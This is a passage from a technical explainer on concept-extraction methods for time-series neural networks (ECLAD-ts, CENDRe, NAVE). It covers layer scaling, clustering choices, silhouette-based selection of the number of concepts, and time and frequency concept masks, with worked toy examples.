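where $a_{\ell,m}$ is the stretched activation of unit $m$ in layer $\ell$. A layer counts for more if its activations vary over a wider range, and also if it simply has more units.

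In the toy example, layer B accounts for 79% of the squared distances summed over all pairs of timesteps, and its scale affects which timesteps look alike. The descriptor of timestep 3, (0.2, 1.5), is closer to the top of the bump at timestep 4 (distance 0.94) than to timestep 2 (distance 1.02). Halving layer B, so that both layers peak at 1, changes these distances to 0.84 and 0.54, which puts timestep 3 closer to the flat signal at timestep 2. This rescaling need not change the network's output, because the next layer's weights could be doubled to compensate exactly.

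The number of units in each layer can skew the distances just as strongly. By the counts above, the last probe layer supplies 512 of 960 entries (about 53%) in ResNet18 but only 32 of 928 (about 3%) in DenseNet121. If all activations varied equally, the deepest layer would dominate the concepts in ResNet18 and barely affect them in DenseNet121. Some of the difference between concepts from two architectures could therefore come from how many units each layer has.

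Neither the ECLAD-ts paper nor the CENDRe paper describes any normalisation of the activations. Posada-Moreno and colleagues' pseudocode for the original ECLAD also passes the descriptors directly to k-means. Before relying on the formula, a user can check whether CENDRe's code rescales anything. CENDRe's second clustering stage uses cosine distance, which ignores a vector's overall length but does not correct the imbalance between its parts.

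NAVE does correct for scale, in two ways. At each pixel it divides a layer's activations by their Euclidean length, so that every layer contributes a vector of length 1. It then multiplies the result by $C_{\min}/(1 + C_\ell)$, where $C_\ell$ is the layer's number of units and $C_{\min}$ that of the shallowest probe layer. Boubekki and colleagues tested these corrections on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with the same random forest as before:

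| Correction | Last three blocks | Last two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Length only | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| Number of units only | 88.7% | 88.0% |
| Both | 86.2% | 89.5% |

Scaling each layer's vector to length 1 raised accuracy by about two points. Adding the second correction lowered it by half a point with two blocks and by four points with three, where the result was worse than with no correction. The second correction probably hurts because vectors of length 1 already carry equal weight however many units they have, so the extra factor makes the deep layers count for less than the shallow ones. In a standard ResNet50, the last three blocks have 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units, which gives factors of about 1, 0.5 and 0.25. In squared distances, the deepest block then counts for a sixteenth as much as the shallowest. The poor result with three blocks on the bird dataset was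 also obtained with both corrections, so adding the third block may be less harmful than the accuracies suggest.

Length normalisation discards how strongly a layer responds. The toy layers have one unit each, so every non-zero activation would become 1, and timestep 3 would get the same descriptor as the top of the bump. Real layers have many units, and normalisation preserves the proportions between them, but a faint trace of a pattern would still look like a full occurrence. A milder option is to divide all activations of a layer by one constant, such as their standard deviation over the dataset times $\sqrt{D_\ell}$. This equalises the layers on average and keeps the difference between weak and strong responses, but it can magnify a layer that contains mostly noise. Neither time series paper tests it. Before choosing a correction, a user can calculate each layer's share of the squared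 distances, as for the toy example, to see whether one is needed.

### Coarse layers and wide receptive fields

Stretching a map adds rows but no detail. The bump in the toy input lasts two timesteps, but the stretched layer B is above zero for six. At timestep 2, where layer A is zero, layer B is 0.5 only because interpolation spreads the neighbouring value.

A standard ResNet18 shortens the series by a factor of 32 by the last stage. CENDRe's synthetic series, which are 400 timesteps long, would have 13 positions there. The shapes planted in those series are 40 timesteps long, so each spans little more than one position. Earlier probe layers have finer resolution, with 100 positions in the first stage, but given the unit counts above, they also have fewer entries for sharpening the borders.

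InceptionTime keeps the full length of the series throughout, so interpolation changes nothing, but its wide receptive field is a problem. Holzapfel and colleagues give 343 timesteps for the network with ten modules, which is consistent with nine modules before the last bottleneck each widening the field by 38. By the same count, bottleneck 6 has a receptive field of 1 + 6 × 38 = 229 timesteps, while a GunPoint recording has only 150. In principle, much of the recording can therefore influence each of that bottleneck's descriptors.

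In practice the influence seems to be more local. In a 2024 trial, Holzapfel and colleagues used an even deeper InceptionTime with 20 modules, and one concept still marked the curve after the main peak wherever it occurred. The receptive field only sets an outer limit, and nearby timesteps can weigh far more than distant ones. Still, a descriptor's position in the table doesn't prove that the evidence lies at that timestep, which is one source of error in the methods' masks.

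### Why the network must be roughly equivariant

Grouping descriptors by similarity makes sense only if a pattern gives similar descriptors wherever it appears. Convolutions provide this through translation equivariance, but layers that shorten the series weaken it. If the bump in the toy network comes one timestep later, layer A's output also shifts by one timestep, but layer B pairs the values differently and gives (0, 0.4, 2, 0.4) instead of (0, 2, 2, 0). After stretching, the descriptor at the top of the bump changes from (1, 2) to (1, 1.6), and the one at the timestep just before it changes from (0.2, 1.5) to (0.2, 0.8).

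That last change is a distance of 0.7, compared with 0.94 between the old flank and the old top. A delay of one timestep has therefore changed the flank's descriptor almost as much as moving to a different part of the pattern would. With a delay of two, the pairs line up again and the old descriptors reappear, except at the end of the series. In the last stage of a ResNet18, this happens only when the delay is a multiple of 32. A large collection of recordings will contain most alignments, and the method relies on descriptors of the same pattern staying closer to one another than to those of other patterns.

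Transformers give no comparable guarantee. Each position in a transformer gathers information from all the others, with weights that depend on their content, and the model usually also receives a code for each absolute position. An overshoot at timestep 110 could therefore have quite different activations from the same overshoot at timestep 125. Transformer activations can still be clustered. Boubekki and colleagues applied NAVE to vision transformers, and with three clusters it separated a woman's hair from the flowers around her. With ten clusters, however, it put the flowers at the top of the picture in a different cluster from those at the bottom. They attribute such splits partly to context. To someone looking for recurring patterns, one kind of object would then look like two concepts.

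Holzapfel and colleagues say that state-space models, like transformers, need a different representation. A state-space model processes the series in order and updates an internal state at each timestep. If its update rule is fixed, it treats all timesteps alike, much as a convolution does. The greater obstacle may then be that the activation at one timestep can depend on all earlier inputs, so the same pattern may get different descriptors after different histories.

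## Clustering the descriptors and setting the number of concepts

ECLAD-ts and CENDRe both start by grouping similar descriptors with k-means, which produces as many clusters as the user specifies. ECLAD-ts treats each cluster as a concept, so the user sets the number of concepts, $K$. CENDRe runs k-means with many more clusters than it needs, then merges them and uses the data to determine when to stop.

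### K-means on the toy example

K-means represents each cluster by its centroid, the mean of its descriptors. It looks for the $K$ centroids $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_K$ that minimise the total squared distance between the descriptors and their nearest centroids:

$$E = \sum_{x} \sum_{t} \min_{j} \|z_t(x) - \gamma_j\|^2.$$

Finding the best centroids is computationally hard in general, so the usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, improves a starting guess. It takes $K$ descriptors as the first centroids, assigns every descriptor to the nearest one, and moves each centroid to the mean of its descriptors. It repeats the last two steps until no descriptor changes cluster.

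The toy network's eight descriptors were (0, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.2, 1.5) and (1, 2), followed by the same four in reverse order. Suppose $K$ is 2 and the descriptors of timesteps 2 and 4 are the first centroids. The descriptor of timestep 3 is slightly closer to that of timestep 4, so timestep 3 joins the top of the bump. Timesteps 3 to 6 then form one cluster with centroid (0.6, 1.75), and the rest form another with centroid (0, 0.25). No descriptor changes cluster after that, and the algorithm stops at $E = 1.14$. ECLAD-ts would report two concepts, the bump with its flanks and the flat signal.

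Starting from timesteps 3 and 4 gives a different result. The cluster at the top contains only timesteps 4 and 5, while the flanks are grouped with the flat signal, and the centroid of that group moves to (0.07, 0.67). Timestep 3 is 0.84 from that centroid and 0.94 from the top's, so it stays in the flat group. The algorithm stops at $E = 2.39$, more than twice the earlier value. This is a local optimum, a solution that neither step can improve although a better one exists. The other five pairs of different descriptors all lead to the better solution, but the starting pair is usually chosen at random, so the algorithm can still end at the worse one.

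### Why the methods work in batches

Holzapfel and colleagues used at least 2,560 series per network in the ECLAD-ts paper. At 400 timesteps each, that makes 1,024,000 descriptors. With 960 entries per descriptor, as in ResNet18, they take up about 3.9 gigabytes in standard 32-bit precision, and Lloyd's algorithm goes through all of them in every round. The memory problem is worse for images, which have a descriptor for every pixel, and Posada-Moreno and colleagues give it as the reason for using mini-batch k-means. Sculley (2010), in *Web-Scale K-Means Clustering*, introduced this variant, which works as follows:

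1. Pick $K$ descriptors at random as centroids and set a counter for each to zero.
2. Draw a random batch of descriptors and find the nearest centroid for each.
3. For each descriptor in the batch, raise its centroid's counter $n$ by one and move the centroid $1/n$ of the way towards the descriptor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new batches for a fixed number of rounds.

If four descriptors have been assigned to the centroid (0.6, 1.75) and the next batch brings another (1, 2), the counter rises to 5 and the centroid moves a fifth of the way toward it, to (0.68, 1.80). The thousandth descriptor will move the centroid by only a thousandth of the distance. Each centroid is therefore the average of all the descriptors ever assigned to it, including those from early rounds that would now belong to a different cluster.

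Sculley tested the mini-batch algorithm on 781,265 news documents, with batches of 1,000. It came close to the full algorithm's best result and was several orders of magnitude faster. With ten clusters, the full algorithm took 134 seconds of processor time, while a mini-batch version that also kept most centroid entries at zero took half a second, with an error 0.4% higher.

Because the steps shrink, the centroids settle down whether or not the solution is good. *Convergence rate of stochastic k-means* (2016) shows that the algorithm gets trapped in a local optimum once it comes close enough. Better starting centroids reduce the risk of getting trapped in a poor one. scikit-learn's *MiniBatchKMeans*, a widely used implementation, defaults to k-means++, which is more likely to choose starting points far from those already chosen. If the first centroid in the toy example is timestep 4, k-means++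 has about a 10% chance of picking one of the flanks next, compared with 29% for a uniform draw.

Schwartzman (2023) proves in *Mini-batch k-means terminates within $O(d/\epsilon)$ iterations* that mini-batches preserve the quality guarantee of k-means++ if they are large enough. The required batch size grows with the square of the descriptor length. For 960 entries and a stopping threshold of 1, it is on the order of 900,000 descriptors, far more than concept extraction uses. The proof also assumes that every descriptor in a batch is an independent random draw, but Posada-Moreno and colleagues process eight whole images at a time, and CENDRe's batches of 3,200 descriptors are equivalent to eight series of 400 timesteps. Descriptors from one recording tend to resemble each other, so such a batch is less varied than a random one, and the order of the recordings can affect the result.

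### Too few or too many concepts

The clustering error $E$ can't be used to choose $K$, because it keeps falling as clusters are added. In the toy example, the lowest possible $E$ is 6.36 with one cluster, 1.14 with two, 0.25 with three and zero with four.

With too few clusters, different patterns share a concept. The examples of one concept then show different shapes, such as the lift in some GunPoint recordings and the overshoot in others. Alternatively, the concept's mask covers most of every series. The importance score averages over these patterns, so it may hide that only one of them matters. Signed scores, as in ECLAD-ts, can even cancel out.

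Too many clusters split one pattern into several concepts. These concepts may always appear next to each other in the same order, for example as the start, middle and end of one slope, or their examples may look the same. Each one also receives only part of the pattern's score, because ECLAD-ts adds up gradients over a concept's timesteps. Another sign of too many clusters is a long list of concepts with scores near zero. When Posada-Moreno and colleagues extracted 20 concepts from a network that inspects glass-fibre textiles, five matched the cues an expert would use, while the other 15 marked various regions of the images and scored below 0.01. Such low-scoring concepts do little harm if the important ones are intact, and encoding several kinds of background may be useful for the network's task.

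When similar features are split into separate concepts, it can be hard to tell whether the split comes from the choice of $K$ or from the network. In a second experiment by Posada-Moreno and colleagues, on carbon-fibre sheets, the two most important of the ten concepts both marked folds, but in different directions. A smaller $K$ might have merged them, although the network may well encode the two directions separately.

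In the ECLAD-ts paper, Holzapfel and colleagues tried 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 concepts and chose which number to display by visual inspection, aiming for pictures that represented the overall results. They acknowledge that all the methods they compared are sensitive to this number. Choosing by eye favours patterns people already recognise. Someone who expects to find the overshoot will probably stop at the first $K$ that isolates it, and may dismiss another setting as noisy because it shows an unfamiliar cue. This is a serious bias for a method meant to uncover shortcuts. The bias affects the displayed examples but not the paper's correctness scores, which pool all five settings.

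For methods with a fixed $K$, the CENDRe paper chooses the number of concepts by measurement instead of by eye. It tries 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 concepts and reports the setting with the highest sRC, the score for how well concept masks match the planted patterns. Users can't choose $K$ this way on real data, because nobody knows the right masks. The selection also favours the fixed-$K$ methods, since sRC is the score used to judge them.

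### Merging micro-centroids

CENDRe clusters the descriptors in two stages. First, mini-batch k-means divides them into 50 small clusters, whose centroids Holzapfel and colleagues call micro-centroids. Average-linkage clustering then merges the micro-centroids into concepts. It starts with each micro-centroid in its own group and repeatedly joins the two groups with the smallest mean distance between their members. A timestep belongs to the concept that contains its nearest micro-centroid.

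The first stage makes the second computationally feasible. CENDRe's experiments use 256 series per run. With 400 timesteps each, these give up to 102,400 descriptors and 5.2 billion pairwise distances, compared with only 1,225 distances for fifty micro-centroids. Merging also allows a concept to have an elongated or curved shape in the space of activations, whereas plain k-means favours compact, roughly spherical clusters.

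Merging uses the cosine distance between two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which depends only on their directions. A weak and a strong response with the same proportions between units, such as (0.5, 1) and (1, 2), have a distance of zero and merge immediately. This is useful if the two are the same pattern at different strengths, but it can also join a pattern to the faint activity around it. In the toy example, the flank at timestep 3 has a cosine distance of 0.054 from the top of the bump and only 0.009 from the flat signal at timestep 2. If all four vectors were micro-centroids, the flank would merge with timestep 2 first. The descriptor (0, 0) has no direction at all, so its cosine distance is undefined, though a vector of several hundred activations will rarely be entirely zero.

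### Choosing K by silhouette

CENDRe considers the groupings with 2 to 10 concepts and keeps the one with the highest mean silhouette. The silhouette measures how much better a point fits its own cluster than the next best one. For micro-centroid $i$, let $a_i$ be its mean distance to the other members of its cluster and $b_i$ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

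A silhouette near 1 means that the point fits its cluster well, and a silhouette of 0 means that it lies on the border between clusters. A negative silhouette means that the point is closer to another cluster. A point that is alone in its cluster has a silhouette of 0 by convention.

Suppose there are six micro-centroids, two each for the lift, the overshoot and the plateau. The two in each pair are 0.1 apart. The lift and the overshoot are 0.3 apart, and both are 1.0 from the plateau. Average linkage first joins the pairs, then the lift with the overshoot.

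| Concepts | $a$, lift and overshoot | $b$, lift and overshoot | Silhouette, lift and overshoot | Silhouette, plateau | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: lift, overshoot, plateau | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 2: lift with overshoot, plateau | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

CENDRe would set the number of concepts to two, although the lift and the overshoot form tight, separate pairs, because the large gap to the plateau outweighs the smaller gap between the lift and the overshoot. If those two were 0.4 apart instead of 0.3, three concepts would score 0.80 and two would score 0.77. An automatic choice can therefore combine two patterns that an engineer would want to tell apart, so the next best $K$ is worth checking too.

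The mean also gives every micro-centroid the same weight, whether it represents ten descriptors or ten thousand. If a rare cue has only one micro-centroid, making it a separate concept adds a silhouette of 0 to the average, so the criterion does not reward isolating it. This could matter for shortcuts that appear in few recordings.

The choice of $K$ is not entirely automatic either, because the search stops at ten. A user who gets ten concepts should raise the limit and try again. The silhouette also needs at least two clusters because $b$ is the distance to another cluster. CENDRe therefore always divides the descriptors, even if they have no real group structure. Holzapfel and colleagues obtained between two and five concepts on five real datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series. Two of the datasets received the minimum of two.

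### The density-based variant

CENDRe can also merge the micro-centroids with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions separated by sparser ones. The user sets a minimum cluster size, here five micro-centroids, and HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data. It labels isolated points as noise and leaves them out of every concept.

The density-based clustering sometimes labels every micro-centroid as noise, so the run produces no concepts. With 50 micro-centroids, this happened in 11 of 297 runs on the synthetic series with planted shapes, and in 5 of 54 runs on a related family with an additional distracting shape. Most of these failures were on datasets that contrast triangles with circles. There were none in 252 runs on the other two synthetic families. Part of the reason may be that 50 points are few for estimating density in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

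The HDBSCAN variant has some advantages when it works. On the series with planted shapes, its mean sRC was 0.633, against 0.651 for the silhouette variant. Its mean sIC, which measures whether high importance goes to concepts that match planted patterns, was 0.858, against 0.792. These averages exclude the failed runs, so they slightly overstate HDBSCAN's performance. Holzapfel and colleagues make the silhouette variant their default because it doesn't need tuning for each dataset, but they suggest that HDBSCAN may be stronger on complex problems where the tuning effort is acceptable.

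### How much the settings and the seed matter

CENDRe replaces one number, $K$, with another, the number of micro-centroids $J$. To find out how much $J$ matters, Holzapfel and colleagues tried ten values between 11 and 3,200 on four synthetic datasets, each with the same 11 random seeds. They then calculated the share of the variance in a score $y$ that $J$ explains by itself:

$$S_J = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_J\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid J]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

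The numerator measures how much the score, averaged over the seeds, differs between values of $J$. Swapping the roles of $J$ and the seed gives the seed's share. The table contains the averages over the four datasets.

| Score | Silhouette: share of $J$ | Silhouette: share of seed | HDBSCAN: share of $J$ | HDBSCAN: share of seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sRC | 0.022 | 0.702 | 0.144 | 0.521 |
| sIC | 0.072 | 0.577 | 0.320 | 0.269 |
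| Number of concepts | 0.010 | 0.159 | 0.416 | 0.020 |

For the silhouette variant, $J$ hardly matters unless it is so small that too few micro-centroids remain for the search over $K$. The largest exception was sIC on one dataset, where $J$ explained 23% of the variance. The HDBSCAN variant is more sensitive to $J$. On one dataset, doubling $J$ added 3.7 concepts on average, presumably because a minimum of five micro-centroids is easier to meet when there are more of them. These results support the default of 50 for the silhouette variant. They don't directly show that $J$ matters less than $K$ in ECLAD-ts, because the study has no matching figure for $K$.

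The seed's share of 0.702 covers both the network and the clustering, because the extraction reuses the seed that trained the network. The study can't separate the variation caused by k-means from the variation caused by networks that have learned different things. The share also doesn't measure how large the variation is. With 50 micro-centroids, over three architectures and 11 seeds, the standard deviation within a dataset was between 0.03 and 0.07 for sRC and between 0.09 and 0.13 for sIC. The importance results of a single run are therefore less dependable than its masks.

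Someone explaining one trained network on real data has no sRC to identify a poor run, so a single extraction could be one of the worse ones. Scikit-learn does not fix the seed by default, so two runs on the same descriptors can differ. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate. A sensible check is to keep the network unchanged, repeat the extraction with several seeds, match the concepts by the timesteps they cover, and rely mainly on those that recur. Retraining the network instead tests whether other networks trained in the same way use the same patterns.

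Such repeats take little time. Holzapfel and colleagues timed the methods on one synthetic dataset, using a workstation with a data-centre graphics card. The ECLAD-ts sweep covers five values of $K$, and the third column gives its total time divided by five.

| Network | ECLAD-ts, full sweep | ECLAD-ts, per value of $K$ | CENDRe with silhouette | CENDRe with HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 102 s | 20 s | 18 s | 15 s |
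| ResNet18 | 88 s | 18 s | 11 s | 11 s |
| DenseNet121 | 251 s | 50 s | 40 s | 35 s |

On ResNet18, CENDRe takes 11 seconds and the ECLAD-ts sweep over $K$ takes 88, but most of the saving comes from skipping the sweep. A user who already knows which $K$ to use would save only about 7 seconds with CENDRe, or 2 seconds on InceptionTime. Five CENDRe runs with different seeds on ResNet18 would take about 55 seconds, still less than one ECLAD-ts sweep.

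## Locating a concept in time, channel and frequency

After clustering, a concept is a group of descriptors, which are lists of activations that an engineer can't interpret. Both methods therefore calculate a concept mask, which marks where in a recording the concept is present. ECLAD-ts takes the mask from the positions of the concept's descriptors. CENDRe calculates which input values those descriptors depend on and can express the result in time or frequency.

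### Masks from the nearest centroid

ECLAD-ts assigns each timestep to the concept with the nearest centroid. For a series $x$, the mask of concept $j$ is

$$m_j(x,t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \gamma_j \text{ is the centroid nearest to } z_t(x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the toy example with two clusters, the centroids are (0.6, 1.75) for the bump and (0, 0.25) for the flat signal. The bump's mask is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), although the bump fills only timesteps 4 and 5. The mask also covers timesteps 3 and 6 because the network's layers spread the response to either side of the bump. Such a mask shows where the network's encoding changes, and that region can be wider than the pattern that causes the change.

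Each timestep belongs to exactly one concept's mask, so even a stretch of signal that is far from every centroid is assigned to some concept. The masks are also binary, so the flank of the bump at timestep 3 counts as much as the top.

### One mask for all channels

The mask has one value per timestep, regardless of the number of channels. For a series with three channels, ECLAD-ts makes three copies, each with the mask in a different channel and zeros in the other two. The copies mark the same timesteps, so they don't show which channel contains the pattern. To distinguish the channels, ECLAD-ts calculates an importance score for each copy. Holzapfel and colleagues show only the copy with the highest score in their figures for a two-channel dataset.

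This can make a pattern appear to come from the wrong channel. Suppose a machine has a vibration sensor and a temperature sensor, and one cluster contains the timesteps with a burst of vibration. The temperature copy marks the same timesteps. If the prediction is sensitive to temperature at those moments for some other reason, the temperature copy may score higher, and the picture will appear to show a temperature pattern. The score measures how a channel affects the prediction at the marked timesteps, not whether that channel is the reason they were clustered together. A single mask also can't represent a pattern in which the temperature rises 20 timesteps after the burst.

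### How much signal one activation covers

Even with a single channel, a descriptor's position shows only roughly where the evidence is, because the receptive fields are wide. The ECLAD-ts paper gives a receptive field of 343 timesteps for InceptionTime, which matches nine modules whose longest filters have length 39. However, *InceptionTime* (Ismail Fawaz, Lucas and colleagues, 2019) uses filters of lengths 10, 20 and 40, which would give 1 + 9 × 39 = 352. CENDRe's settings also list 40, and neither the ECLAD-ts paper nor the CENDRe paper mentions 39. The software probably shortens even-length filters by one so that they have a middle timestep. The table gives both versions for the four probe layers.

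| Probe layer | Modules before it | Receptive field, length 39 | Receptive field, length 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck 6 | 6 | 229 | 235 |
| Bottleneck 7 | 7 | 267 | 274 |
| Bottleneck 8 | 8 | 305 | 313 |
| Bottleneck 9 | 9 | 343 | 352 |

All of these exceed the 150 timesteps of a GunPoint recording. Methods that cluster input segments, such as MultiVISION and the MTS2Graph of Younis and colleagues, cut out the whole receptive field of each active unit. At bottleneck 9, the receptive field extends 171 timesteps to either side, so every GunPoint segment is the complete recording, and the clusters group whole recordings instead of the patterns within them. On CENDRe's synthetic series of 400 timesteps, a segment can be 343 timesteps long, while the planted shape takes up 40. When Holzapfel and colleagues ran MultiVISION on these data, it split the signal into broad stretches whose borders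 followed neither planted shape.

Nearest-centroid masks have the opposite problem, because they mark one timestep per descriptor, however much of the signal contributed to it. A filter of length 39 with all its weight at the first position responds 19 timesteps after the pattern. In GunPoint, which is recorded at 30 values per second, that is a delay of about 0.6 seconds. Training does not prevent this, because the network averages over time before its final layer and the average is the same wherever the response occurs. A mask could therefore be displaced by the same amount in every recording and still look consistent.

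In practice, the displacement is probably far smaller than the receptive field allows. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how strongly each input value influences a unit, using the derivative of the unit's activation. Values near the centre reach the unit along many paths through the layers, and values at the edge along very few. In a stack of $n$ layers with equal weights and filter length $k$, the influence approaches a bell curve with standard deviation

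$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

For nine layers with filters of length 39, the standard deviation is 34 timesteps, so about 95% of the influence comes from the middle 135 of the 343 timesteps. This still assumes the whole signal passes through the longest filters. If filters of lengths 39, 19 and 9 contribute equally, the standard deviation falls to 22 timesteps and the middle 95% spans about 89. For bottleneck 6, the corresponding figures are 18 and 72.

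These numbers are rough estimates for InceptionTime, since the theory assumes either equal weights or independent random ones. Luo and colleagues also found that residual connections make the effective field smaller, and that it can grow during training. If the estimate is about right, a descriptor in GunPoint draws on roughly half the recording, but mostly on the about 20 timesteps on either side of its position. A nearest-centroid mask would then mark the right part of the movement, but its borders would be unreliable.

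### The presence score

CENDRe calculates its masks in two steps. It first measures how clearly a timestep belongs to its concept, and then finds the input values that would make it belong more clearly. The first step starts from a similarity between a descriptor $z$ and a micro-centroid $\mu$,

$$d(z,\mu) = \frac{1}{1 + \|z - \mu\|},$$

which is 1 when the two coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. For a timestep $t$ that belongs to concept $k$, the presence score is the similarity to its own micro-centroid minus the mean similarity to the micro-centroids of all other concepts:

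$$\rho_k(x,t) = d\big(z_t(x), \mu_{\text{own}}\big) - \frac{1}{|\bar{\mathcal J}_k|} \sum_{j \in \bar{\mathcal J}_k} d\big(z_t(x), \mu_j\big),$$

where $\bar{\mathcal J}_k$ is the set of micro-centroids outside concept $k$. The two centroids of the toy example can serve as micro-centroids, one for each concept.

| | Timestep 3 (flank) | Timestep 4 (top) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the bump's centroid | 0.47 | 0.47 |
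| Similarity to the bump's centroid | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Distance to the flat signal's centroid | 1.27 | 2.02 |
| Similarity to the flat signal's centroid | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Presence score | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The flank and the top are equally far from the bump's centroid, so only the comparison with the flat signal distinguishes them. That comparison gives the top the higher score.

CENDRe averages the scores over all timesteps of the recording that belong to the concept. In the toy example, timesteps 3 to 6 have a mean presence $\bar\rho_k$ of 0.29. If no timestep belongs to the concept, its presence is zero.

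### Turning the score into a mask

The time mask is the gradient of the mean presence with respect to the input, with negative values replaced by zero:

$$m_k^{\text{time}}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\nabla_x \bar\rho_k(x)\big).$$

The gradient has a separate value for each timestep and channel, so it doesn't need copying. In the example with the two sensors, if none of the concept's descriptors depends on temperature, the gradient in the temperature channel is zero and that channel's mask is empty. If the temperature rise matters but comes 20 timesteps later, the mask can mark it at that later time. The gradient also locates the source of a displaced response, so for the filter that responds 19 timesteps late, the mask lies on the pattern itself. Unlike the masks of ECLAD-ts, these masks can overlap between concepts or leave part of the series unmarked.

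The gradient measures sensitivity, though, which can give surprising results. In the toy network, it is about 0.09 at timesteps 3 and 6 but only about 0.03 at timesteps 4 and 5, so the mask is strongest just outside the bump. This happens because the flank's activations are lower than the centroid's and the top's are higher. Raising the signal at timestep 3 moves the flank towards the centroid, which increases the presence. Raising it at timestep 4 also lifts the flank but pushes the top further from the centroid, and the two effects largely cancel.

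In the CENDRe paper, when a network is trained to distinguish squares from triangles, ECLAD-ts marks the whole square, while CENDRe emphasises its corners. Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that the signal differs most recognisably from the background at the corners, and that the network may use only part of the shape. That may be right, but in the calculation above, the toy network's mask favours the edges of the bump for a different reason, which is how the presence score works.

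The similarity changes fastest close to a micro-centroid, with a gradient of length $1/(1+\|z-\mu\|)^2$. At timestep 4, the pull towards the bump's centroid has length 0.46, and the push away from the flat signal's centroid has length 0.11. The mask therefore depends mainly on what would make a timestep more typical of its own group, and less on what distinguishes the concept from others. With 50 micro-centroids, a timestep will often be even closer to its own micro-centroid, which strengthens the imbalance. A user could test whether the network relies on the square's corners by rounding them off, leaving the rest of the square alone, and checking whether the logits change.

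Raw gradients are noisy, so CENDRe averages them over five copies of the recording, each with a little random noise added. For display, it also smooths the mask with a moving average over five positions, so very narrow features are wider in the displayed mask than in the unsmoothed one.

### Showing the same concept as frequencies

Time masks are of little use when the pattern is a tone. Take a series of four timesteps that contains one full wave, (0, 1, 0, −1), and suppose that a concept's presence is the second value minus the fourth, which is 2 here. The gradient is (0, 1, 0, −1), which is also a wave, and the time mask keeps only its crest, (0, 1, 0, 0). In a longer recording, the mask would be a row of crests, and the frequency would be hard to read from it.

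The Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves. For each frequency it gives a complex number $X = u + iv$, which contains the wave's amplitude, $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, and its phase, meaning how far it is shifted in time. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, show how to use this transform to explain a network trained on ordinary time series. They place the transform $\phi$ and its inverse in front of the network $f$:

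$$f(x) = f\big(\phi^{-1}(\phi(x))\big).$$

The transform and its inverse cancel, so every activation and prediction stays the same and the network needs no retraining. But the gradient calculation can now stop between them, where the inputs are frequencies instead of timesteps. CENDRe uses this for the presence score. The clusters don't change, so the time mask and the frequency mask describe the same concept.

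A frequency has two numbers, $u$ and $v$, but a mask needs only one. CENDRe uses the sensitivity to the logarithm of the power $P = u^2 + v^2$ while the phase stays fixed. Its formula follows in four steps:

1. Raising $\log P$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ multiplies the power by about $1 + \varepsilon$.
2. The amplitude is the square root of the power, so it grows by a factor of about $1 + \varepsilon/2$.
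3. With a fixed phase, $u$ and $v$ grow by the same factor, which adds $u\varepsilon/2$ to one and $v\varepsilon/2$ to the other.
4. The presence changes by each of these amounts times the matching derivative. Adding the two products and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the sensitivity.

$$\frac{\partial \bar\rho_k}{\partial \log P} = \frac{1}{2}\left(u\,\frac{\partial \bar\rho_k}{\partial u} + v\,\frac{\partial \bar\rho_k}{\partial v}\right)$$

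The CENDRe paper writes the right-hand side in the equivalent form $\Re(\overline{X}\,\nabla_X \bar\rho_k)$, the real part of a product of complex numbers. The frequency mask keeps this quantity's positive values.

For the four-timestep wave, the transform gives zero for the mean and for the fastest oscillation, and $u = 0$, $v = -2$ for one cycle per series. In terms of $u$ and $v$, the presence is $-v$, so its derivative with respect to $v$ is −1 and the formula gives ½ × (−2) × (−1) = 1. The mask over the three frequencies is therefore (0, 1, 0), with its only nonzero entry at the wave's frequency. Increasing the power by 1% increases the amplitude by 0.5%, which raises the presence from 2 to 2.01 and confirms the sensitivity of 1.

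The logarithm avoids a division by $P$, which would produce huge values at frequencies that are almost absent. It also means that a frequency with no power always gets a value of zero, however strongly the network would react to it. If a concept stands for the absence of a high-pitched tone, its frequency mask therefore can't mark the missing tone. If a trace of the tone remains, strengthening it would make the concept less present, so its value is negative and the mask discards it.

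### Evidence for the frequency view

The formula multiplies each derivative by its input value, a method called gradient × input. Vielhaben and colleagues compared it with the plain gradient in a test with known answers. They generated signals of 2,560 timesteps from sine waves and trained a small network to detect which of four frequencies were present. The network was almost always right, so its explanations should single out those four frequencies. With little noise, gradient × input placed 94% of its positive relevance on the correct frequencies, compared with 51% for the plain gradient. With strong noise, the figures were 80% and 46%.

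This supports CENDRe's choice of formula, but the test used a fully connected network and explained the network's output rather than the presence of a concept.

Another of their experiments shows why the frequency view matters for finding shortcuts. They trained a convolutional network on recordings of spoken digits, with low-pitched noise added only to the zeros. The network then classified 98% of recordings with added noise as zero, whichever digit the speaker said. In the time view, the explanation differed from a normal network's mainly in that the silent parts at the beginning and end had become relevant. In the frequency view, the relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. An engineer could recognise a recording fault far more easily from the frequency view.

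The length of the recording limits the resolution of the frequency view. A GunPoint recording has 150 values sampled at 30 per second, which gives 76 frequencies spaced 0.2 Hz apart. The moving average over five positions then covers 1 Hz, so peaks less than 1 Hz apart tend to merge in the displayed mask.

### Time and frequency together

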